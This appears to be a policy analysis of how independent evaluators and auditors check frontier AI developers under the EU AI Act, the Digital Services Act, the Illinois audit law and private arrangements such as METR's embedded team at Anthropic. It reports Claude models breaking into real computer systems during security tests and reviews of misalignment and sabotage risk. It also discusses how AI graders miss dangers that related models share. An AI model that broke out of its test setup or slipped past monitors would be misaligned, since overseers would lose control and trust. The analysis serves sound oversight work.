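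The certificate also gives Sorrel no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. A certifier could instead audit Sorrel against EN 18286, which would be better evidence of compliance with Article 17. Neither certificate would show that the ranking tool meets the Act's requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight. An employer choosing a tool would learn more from an independent test of shortlisting rates by sex, age and ethnic group.

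### The duty to evaluate general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The Act places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

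Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. As part of this evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

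The article does not specify who should do the evaluation. A recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which leaves the choice to the developer. The evaluation does not lead to a declaration of conformity or CE marking. The Commission supervises the developers directly, and since 2 August 2026 it can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information.

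### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, as long as the Commission considers it adequate. But the 2026 amendments confirm that the Code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives them no presumption of conformity.

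With two exceptions, the Code requires a developer to evaluate a model internally and have independent external evaluators test it for systemic risks.

The first applies when the model is at least as safe as a reference model, usually one that has already had the full risk assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, and must have no known differences expected to increase the risk. This makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. However, the developer makes the comparison, so whether anyone else tests the model depends on the developer's own test results.

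The second exception applies when the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite starting early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 working days. The developer must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect trade secrets. Few organisations meet all these requirements for risks such as biological weapons. A developer that offered a low fee and a tight schedule might well find nobody, so the AI Office should ask to see the offer before it accepts that no qualified evaluator was available.

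#### What "independent" means

Under the Code's glossary, an independent evaluator should have no current financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer and should reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The developer may still pay for the work, as long as the evaluator does not depend on the payment. The Code sets no threshold between an evaluator that earns 3% of its income from one developer, which would surely qualify, and one that earns 70%, which surely would not. The developer that wants to hire the evaluator is the first to judge whether it is independent. The Code also has no cooling-off period for former employees, so someone who left the developer last month could lead an evaluator.

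An evaluator can also depend on a developer without receiving any money. If its reputation depends on testing unreleased models, it may fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. The Code reduces this risk after a model's release by requiring developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for research, publish their selection criteria, and not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings. Developers still choose the evaluators, however, and the safeguards help least before release, when a bad result would be most inconvenient for the developer.

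### Experts whom the Commission appoints

Article 92 creates a more independent kind of evaluator. The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. The developer has no say in choosing these experts, who would reach the highest grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

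Many of the experts appointed under Article 92 will probably come from the scientific panel, a group that advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. Article 68 sets the panel's conflict of interest rules, and its selection criteria also apply to Article 92 experts from outside the panel. Each expert must be independent from *any* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the one under examination. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. The AI Office must have procedures for preventing conflicts. Member states can also use the panel, and under the 2026 amendments they pay the same fees as the Commission.

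An organisation that tests models for several frontier developers under contract could count as independent under the Code but fail this test. The rule is attractive because an expert with no clients in the industry has no business there to lose, but read literally, it would exclude many people. A university that develops software to mark exams and uses it under its own name is a provider of a high-risk AI system, so its professors would not be independent of every provider, even if they had never received money from an AI company. The AI Office should read the rule as a ban on significant ties to companies that sell AI, and say publicly how it treats research grants, free computing time and recent employment.

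The larger limitation is that investigations under Article 92 are occasional. The Commission needs a reason to open one and must first consult the member states' representatives on the European AI Board. Most models will go on sale after being tested only by the developer and the evaluators it chose.

### A developer's evaluation team as an in-house body

Since developers will continue to do most of the testing, it is worth asking whether their own teams could work under the EU's rules for accredited in-house bodies. The AI Act makes no provision for such bodies, but a developer could meet many of the conditions anyway:

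| Condition for an in-house body | Could a frontier developer's evaluation team meet it today? |
|---|---|
| It is a separate and distinct part of the company | Yes |
| It works only for its own company | Yes, if it does not test models for others |
| Its staff have no role in making the product | Only if the developer separates testing from training |
| Its reporting lines protect its impartiality | Yes, but no accreditation body examines them |
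| It gives the authorities information on request | Yes, the AI Office can already demand it |
| It has accreditation for the tests it performs | For some simple tests at most |
| It tests against requirements that the company did not set | No equivalent for most systemic risks |

Keeping testers out of development is hard because their colleagues need the test results to fix the model. Suppose testers find that a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent in 30 out of 1,000 attempts. Their colleagues will want those 30 prompts to train the model to refuse. If the testers share the prompts and later reuse them, the model may pass because it has learned to refuse those prompts, even though others still work. Testers who design the safeguards also face a self-review threat. A developer could solve both problems with two teams, one that helps with training and another that keeps its tests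 secret and judges the finished model.

Reporting lines are easier to arrange. The Code already requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The person responsible for assurance could run the second team and report to the board instead of to the head of research. Developers must also give these people enough staff, information and computing power. A team that has to keep asking for computing time is not very independent. Financial pressure would remain, because many employees of AI companies own shares or options, and a tester who delays a release may reduce her own wealth. The rules for in-house bodies do not address this.

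The comparison is weaker for accreditation. A laboratory can become accredited for a measurement if its method is sound, it knows the margin of error and its results agree with those of other laboratories. Measurements of Sorrel's shortlisting rates or of how often a model writes working code could meet these conditions. It is much harder to see how an accreditation body would approve a method for deciding whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. There is no reference model for which the correct answer is known. The tests also go out of date quickly as models improve, while an accreditation cycle lasts for years.

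The last condition has no AI equivalent for most systemic risks. A company that tests its own pressure vessels uses a limit set by a law or a standard, and a vessel that bursts below that limit fails. Frontier developers write their own risk thresholds and can revise them. Even a separate, well-funded and honest evaluation team would still be measuring the model against thresholds set by its employer.

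Hiring tools are a better candidate. Legislators could require larger providers such as Sorrel to have an accredited in-house team measure error and shortlisting rates for groups named in the law and check them against limits set in law. This would not require notified bodies, and an authority could repeat the measurements.

AI also creates a problem that the rules for in-house bodies never had to address. Developers increasingly use their own models to run tests and grade the answers, and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that related models tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the tested model gives a dangerous answer without recognising the danger in 20% of cases, and the grading model also misses the danger in 20% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it in only 4% of cases. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it in 12%, and if the errors are identical, the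 grader catches none of the dangerous answers. A human tester with no ties to the training team does not remove this problem if she relies on a related model for grading. She can reduce it by checking a random sample of the grades herself or by using a model from another developer.

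## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers began inviting outsiders to test their models before any law required it, so the terms of this testing come mostly from private agreements. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice now commit to outside evaluation of many models, but they still choose the evaluator. The best-documented evaluator is METR, a California nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR has repeatedly reviewed the safety claims of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since October 2026, some METR staff have worked inside Anthropic.

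### Who controls an evaluation

AI developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Some developers have also withheld details of their models or allowed very little time for the tests.

Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that carry out or promote independent evaluation, so they have an interest in reform. But METR's record supports their point about access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of the evaluations in partnership with the developer, and the other three concerned Chinese models that anyone could download.

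Evaluators disagree about payment. METR accepts no payment for this work. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, as evaluators in older industries do. It refuses pay that depends on the findings and excludes staff with a financial interest in a developer from the work. Payment makes an evaluator depend on its clients, but if evaluators must work for free, only organisations that can find donors can do the work.

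### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in Anthropic in 2025. A ban on developers' money still allows donations from people who gain when a developer does well, though this does not show that the donors influence METR.

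METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and customers normally pay for them. The 2008 EU Decision requires notified bodies to be free of financial inducements, so an authority applying it would at least ask what the tokens are worth. METR could address most of this concern by publishing the yearly value of the tokens it receives from each developer.

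Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR checks the argument. In March, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, however, METR (2026) concluded that another report did not adequately support its claim of low risk from automated research. METR published an updated review alongside the original to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

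The reviews that followed in the autumn differed greatly in what METR could see:

| | October review | November assessment and review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether Anthropic's models might act against its intentions | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research |
| What METR saw | The internal risk report only | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto it or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
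| How Anthropic used that power | No veto and no redactions | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR changed some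 wording but none of its conclusions.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

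These findings show that the evaluator does not simply approve whatever its host writes. They also came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the redactions make the November findings hard to check. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up its competitors, which is credible for evidence about research methods. The ability to redact would also let it remove evidence that was merely embarrassing, and an outsider could not tell which kind had been removed.

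As a safeguard, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. This matters because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator or a regulator with access to the unredacted text could help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving full reports to company boards and in some cases to regulators, with a shorter version for the public.

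### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their tasks would include reporting incidents and checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI made a similar commitment that month, before both companies joined a voluntary accord with the White House. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started.

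Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it has given up its veto over publication. This is an improvement even though Anthropic did not use the veto in October, because an evaluator may soften a draft it expects the company to block.

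Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. However, a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with resident inspectors at American nuclear plants has the same flaw, because a public regulator employs those inspectors. The regulator also moves them to another plant after at most seven years.

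Gyges underrates publicity, since expelling METR now would be front-page news. But publicity does little to prevent smaller obstruction, such as a dataset that arrives three weeks late or a manager who never has time for an interview. METR could expose such obstruction by publishing how many of its requests Anthropic granted, delayed and refused.

OpenAI named its first embedded assessors in November, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, a competitor of OpenAI partly owns one of OpenAI's evaluators. The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider's competitors, though the Act does not apply to this kind of evaluation. The announcements give no sign that Anthropic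 controls Goodfire, and a small stake is unlikely to bias Goodfire's findings much. Confidentiality is the bigger worry, because an embedded assessor sees plans that OpenAI would never show a rival.

### Accenture as an evaluator

Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting company with revenue of about $70 billion a year, as an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues describe the plan as a full-service evaluation practice and cite it as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it.

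Accenture does not issue certificates for Claude, so the rules for certifiers do not bind it. They are still a useful test. Helping a bank to install Claude is not consultancy in the sense of ISO/IEC 17065, because the client is the bank and not Anthropic. But the standard separately bars a certifier from installing or distributing a product that it certifies, and the 2008 Decision bars installers too. The result depends on where in the group the evaluators work:

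| Test | Evaluators inside Accenture | Evaluators in a separate company owned by Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Forbidden (4.2.6) | Allowed, if the two companies' staff are separate and the risk is under control (4.2.7, 4.2.8) |
| Decision 768/2008 | Forbidden (R17) | Left to judgement |
| AI Evaluator Forum's open letter | Unacceptable if Accenture's other business with Anthropic is significant | Unclear, because the letter does not mention parent companies |
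| Anthropic's own criteria | Acceptable, if Accenture owns no Anthropic shares and does not depend on the company | The same |

The letter in the third row is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in September. The signatories ask developers to avoid evaluators that have "other significant commercial business with them". Anthropic's criteria test whether the evaluator is *dependent* on the developer, a much easier test for a very large company to pass. Accenture could comfortably survive losing every Claude project, but the loss might matter much more to the partners who run those projects.

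This is also one of the few real cases of the advocacy threat, because Accenture's consultants recommend Claude to customers while their colleagues assess its risks. A damning evaluation would hurt both companies' sales.

Accenture still has advantages as an evaluator. It has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, and most of them come from outside the small circle of people who work on AI safety. It would suit tasks with clear answers, such as checking whether Anthropic logged access to its models as its policy requires. For questions of judgement, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable, its commercial tie to Anthropic is a good reason to choose someone else. At a minimum, each evaluation should state how much Accenture earns from Claude.

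### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

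The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

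An outsider cannot settle this without seeing the messages. A company may have good grounds to dismiss people who handle secrets carelessly, even when the recipient is a legitimate evaluator. But it can also easily use a confidentiality policy against employees who tell an evaluator more than it would like.

Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who is unsure which messages to METR are allowed will probably send fewer of them. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an embedded evaluator, and a confidential way to raise disputed cases with someone outside the company. American toy manufacturers that own a test laboratory must already let the laboratory's employees report pressure confidentially to the regulator.

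### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The FrontierMath case is simpler and concerns disclosure. The research group Epoch AI introduced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 to test AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December. That day, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%.

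Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known who was paying. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal.

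In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably let the earlier one use more computing power, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But if mathematicians and readers had known about the funding in November, they could have asked about access to the answers before the high score appeared.

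Disclosure would only have revealed a reason for concern. The better safeguard was a set of problems that Epoch held back from OpenAI. If a model scores 25% on the problems its developer has seen and 24% on the hidden ones, the developer's access has made little difference. A score of 8% on the hidden ones would need explaining. This comparison works like a back-check and doesn't require anyone to trust the sponsor.

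### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the September letter, is a network of twelve research organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and attach to each report. METR helped write the standard, according to its *Careers* page, and has used the checklist in its reports.

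The standard's main rule on independence is that the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist covers, among other things, shares held by the developer or its competitors, and whether any evaluation staff currently work for them. Shares that belong to a spouse or dependant also count.

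The September letter goes further for embedded evaluators, calling for "full editorial control", no pay that depends on findings, and openness about methods, access and the terms of the evaluation. On a strict reading, editorial control rules out Anthropic's redactions. The forum could resolve this by letting a developer remove facts on narrow grounds such as security, but never letting it remove a conclusion or the statement that something is missing.

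Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 covers too few ties. It covers current jobs but not recent ones, past consulting or job offers, and it has no question about siblings or friends. It also doesn't ban control by a competitor, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake in it. Scientific journals commonly ask about ties from several past years, for example four at *PNAS*. Bak-Coleman mentions a METR researcher who had left OpenAI and later worked on a report covering OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

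During the November assessment of Anthropic, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with the company about a job, yet the answer to the checklist's question about current employment is, correctly, "No." METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks elsewhere in the report, and AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably required it. The gap in the checklist is still serious, because a less scrupulous evaluator could answer every question truthfully without disclosing such talks.

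Disclosure is also too weak a remedy when evaluators negotiate for jobs with the developers they evaluate. Under IESBA's code, an accountant who enters job negotiations with an audit client must tell the accounting firm, which can then take that person off the audit. AEF-1 could require anyone negotiating for a job with a developer to stop evaluating it. This would be a small burden, and evaluators would not have to criticise a possible future employer.

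### A small circle of people

Conflict of interest rules mostly assume that a regulator can replace a conflicted assessor, which is difficult when most qualified people know each other. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces several careers through the field. A METR board member used to advise Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another evaluator, once advised OpenAI on policy and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds now support METR.

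METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, many METR staff would have to recuse themselves from work on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

The usual remedies do not work well here. Rotation may replace one evaluator with another from the same social circle. A three-year bar on former employees, like the one for medical devices, would exclude many of the people who know how a frontier developer trains its models. Evaluators could still apply the bar to whoever signs the conclusions, and let people who recently left the developer explain technical matters to the team.

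Shared beliefs are even harder to address, because they involve no money and recusal can't remove them. Many people at both developers and evaluators came to the field because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much work on AI risk. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked evaluators for these ties.

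Critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Someone who fears catastrophe may exaggerate a model's danger, or may be too trusting of a developer who shares the fear. Kalkar and colleagues argue that outside evaluation also concentrates on catastrophic risks and pays little attention to everyday harms. A team could be impartial about whether a model helps to build weapons and never ask whether it gives women worse career advice. The September letter proposes embedding several organisations with different expertise and letting them publish their disagreements. This seems right, provided that some of them come from outside the circle. The need for outsiders is the strongest argument for companies like Accenture, and for public institutes and universities without such commercial ties.

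### When the auditor relies on the developer's model

An evaluator can also depend on a developer's technology. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why this is hard to avoid. In four incidents during security tests, Claude models broke into real computer systems after a faulty setup connected them to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years.

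The search found the four known incidents again, and no others of similar or worse severity. But four incidents are a small test, since a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude might also overlook behaviour that another version of Claude would not recognise as wrong. Checking a random sample by hand would hardly help, because the incidents are so rare. An outside evaluator could instead hide a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

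Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects and taking the lowest as the overall grade. Their scale for who controls the auditor is only one of the three. The second grade concerns the underlying model and tools, and the third concerns the evidence, which gets a higher grade the harder it would be to falsify. They do not grade METR, but the scale fits its work at Anthropic quite well:

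| | Grade 0 | Grade 3 | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | The developer reviews itself | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | At most 2, because Anthropic chose METR and can end its access |
| Underlying model | The audited model does the checking | A person or a conventional program repeats the check | 0 where Claude screens Claude's transcripts, 3 where a person reads them |
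| Evidence | The AI's own account of what it did | Records from protected hardware that the company could not have fabricated | Probably 1, for logs that Anthropic controls |

METR's overall grade would therefore be at most 1, even if it had no social or financial ties to Anthropic. Raising the grade for evidence would take technical changes, such as sending an outsider a digital fingerprint of each log as soon as the log is created, so that later changes can be detected.

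Ghanem and Al-Bander also show why adding AI reviewers has limited value if they share a model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, *n* reviewers provide the equivalent of *n* / (1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent opinions. Five reviewers then provide about 1.7, and a hundred provide just under two. In one calculation, an ordinary internal audit of an AI agent finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure is based on assumptions rather than measurements, including the assumption that 90% of the AI reviewer's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent.

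Taking the lowest of the three grades is sensible for a warning label, because falsified logs can mislead even the most independent auditor. But it gives an audit with grades 3, 3 and 1 the same result as one with 1, 1 and 1, although the first is much better. Evaluators should therefore publish all three grades.

### Is close access worth the loss of distance?

Brundage and colleagues make the best case for close access. They argue that much of what matters about a model's safety is confidential for good reasons and takes an expert to interpret, so publishing more documents cannot replace an auditor who sees the confidential information. For example, an evaluator who had never been inside Anthropic could hardly have measured how much AI was speeding up its research. Three of the co-authors are from METR, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The paper describes four levels of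 assurance and places the best practice as of January 2026 at the first. Reaching the second would require more access to internal information and less reliance on the company's word, and embedded evaluators could make both possible.

The fourth security incident also supports the case for close access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts involving internet access. Its staff noticed them in August 2026 while assembling material for METR. The prospect of outside review therefore helped, even though METR did not find the incident itself. A distant inspector with the right to demand the same transcripts might have had the same effect.

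Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that a desk at Anthropic is of little use to an evaluator without good tests. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, likewise stressed expertise and repeatable tests in an EconoTimes report on METR's new access. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that embedding evaluators makes it seem normal for evaluation to happen on the developer's terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, acknowledges that METR's working relationships with the companies shaped the process.

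Evaluators can have access to a company's information without becoming close to its staff. Tax inspectors, for example, can read a company's accounts whether or not the company likes them, because the law gives them access. METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and the need to keep that goodwill is part of why METR has lost some distance from the company. Until evaluators have legal rights of access, they could divide the work within their own teams. Staff based at the developer's offices would collect the evidence, and colleagues with no contact with the company would write the conclusions. Those colleagues would still see only what the embedded staff brought back, so some of them should be free to visit unannounced and look for themselves.

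## Laws and proposals for independent auditors of AI companies

METR works at Anthropic by invitation, but from 2028, Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and show it whatever it reasonably needs. The closest precedent already in operation is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Under both laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor.

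### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit assesses how well they meet their duties under the Act, such as handling reports of illegal content and limiting risks to children. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the conditions for the auditor. The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services on the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months afterwards. It may not have done these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

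The ban on later services addresses an incentive that a check of past contracts would miss. An auditor who hopes to sell the platform compliance work after the audit has a reason to be lenient. The Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act Recommendations for strengthening auditing regime* (2021), a critique of the draft law, noted that platforms would pay for their own audits and recommended that legislators separate auditing from consulting. Legislators did separate them for the matters being audited, but they kept the rule that platforms pay for their own audits.

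*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how DSA audits work, interprets the ban broadly. Its examples of services that create a conflict include consultancy, training, software development, content moderation and even occasional tests of a moderation system. But it states that the ban should not exclude firms that audit the platform's accounts. EY audits the accounts of Alphabet and Meta, and carried out the first DSA audits of Google's and Meta's services. A firm that does both kinds of audit can lose much more than the DSA fee if it displeases its client.

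The ten-year limit is also loose. The first audits covered a period that began in August 2023, so no platform will have to change auditors under the limit before 2033.

The platform must check that the auditor meets the conditions before it signs the contract. The auditor attaches the contract and the supporting evidence to its report, so the Commission can also check. No public body licenses these auditors or routinely inspects their work. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 37, but the Act has no penalty for an auditor who is merely lenient.

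#### The platform's own benchmarks

The Commission wants auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses. Suppose a platform aims to deal with 70% of reports of illegal content within a week, and manages 72%. An auditor who considers the platform compliant by that benchmark, but thinks 70% is too low, should give the result "positive with comments". The platform has then set the standard for its own audit, much as a provider does under internal control, except that an outside auditor signs the result.

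Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms wrote most of them, and auditors found breaches at several platforms. This is mildly encouraging about auditors who are paid by their clients, but it does not show how much they missed. The Commission's own investigations could help to show this, because they cover some of the same duties in the same years. When the Commission finds a serious breach where the auditor gave a clean result, it should ask the auditor to explain.

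#### AI systems inside large platforms

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave these audits a second use. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the European Parliament and Council treat the DSA's risk assessment and audit as the "first point of entry" for assessing it. If a social network adds a chatbot for teenagers, the first outsider to assess it may therefore be the auditor the network chose. The AI Office can still investigate the chatbot under the AI Act and appoint its own independent auditors. For the few high-risk systems that need a notified body, the Commission chooses the assessor under Article 75(1e).

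According to one of the amendments' recitals, authorities need the company's consent to use information they obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. If a DSA auditor described a fault in the chatbot in a confidential part of its report, the AI Office might therefore have to ask the company for the same facts again.

### Illinois requires an audit

The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to add compulsory yearly audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

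The audit requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

Kalkar and colleagues summarise this as requiring auditors to be "financially independent" of developers, which is stronger than the clause itself. An auditor that owns shares in a developer clearly has a financial interest in it, but one that earns 60% of its income from the developer may not have one in the Act's sense, because the Act allows fees without limit. The audit provisions also do not mention consultancy, rotation or cooling-off periods. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could argue that a commercial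 partnership is not a financial interest either, and a court might agree.

The audit report must list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it. An auditor discussing a job with the developer would therefore have to disclose this, but could stay on the audit. The Act also creates a small self-review threat, because an auditor that finds a deviation from the rules must include any recommendations for improvement in its report, and the same auditor may have to judge a year later how well those recommendations worked.

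#### What the auditor sees and who reads the report

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer defines the danger thresholds in the framework, so the audit largely checks whether the developer followed its own rules. The audit does not have to include any testing of models.

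The auditor's right of access is better than METR's because it does not depend on the developer's goodwill. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Without notes, the auditor will struggle to defend a harsh conclusion later, and a second auditor will find it hard to check the work.

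Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. The Act does not clearly give the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency a right to the full report. But another provision keeps any unredacted copies they hold out of public records, so legislators seem to have expected that they would sometimes have one.

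A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. The penalties don't apply to careless auditors. Auditors don't need a licence, but they must have demonstrated competence and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

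The section that protects employees also has a gap. A developer may not punish its safety staff for reporting a danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or a manager with the right responsibilities, but the list does not include the auditor. Given the dismissals at OpenAI, legislators should add the auditor before the first audits begin.

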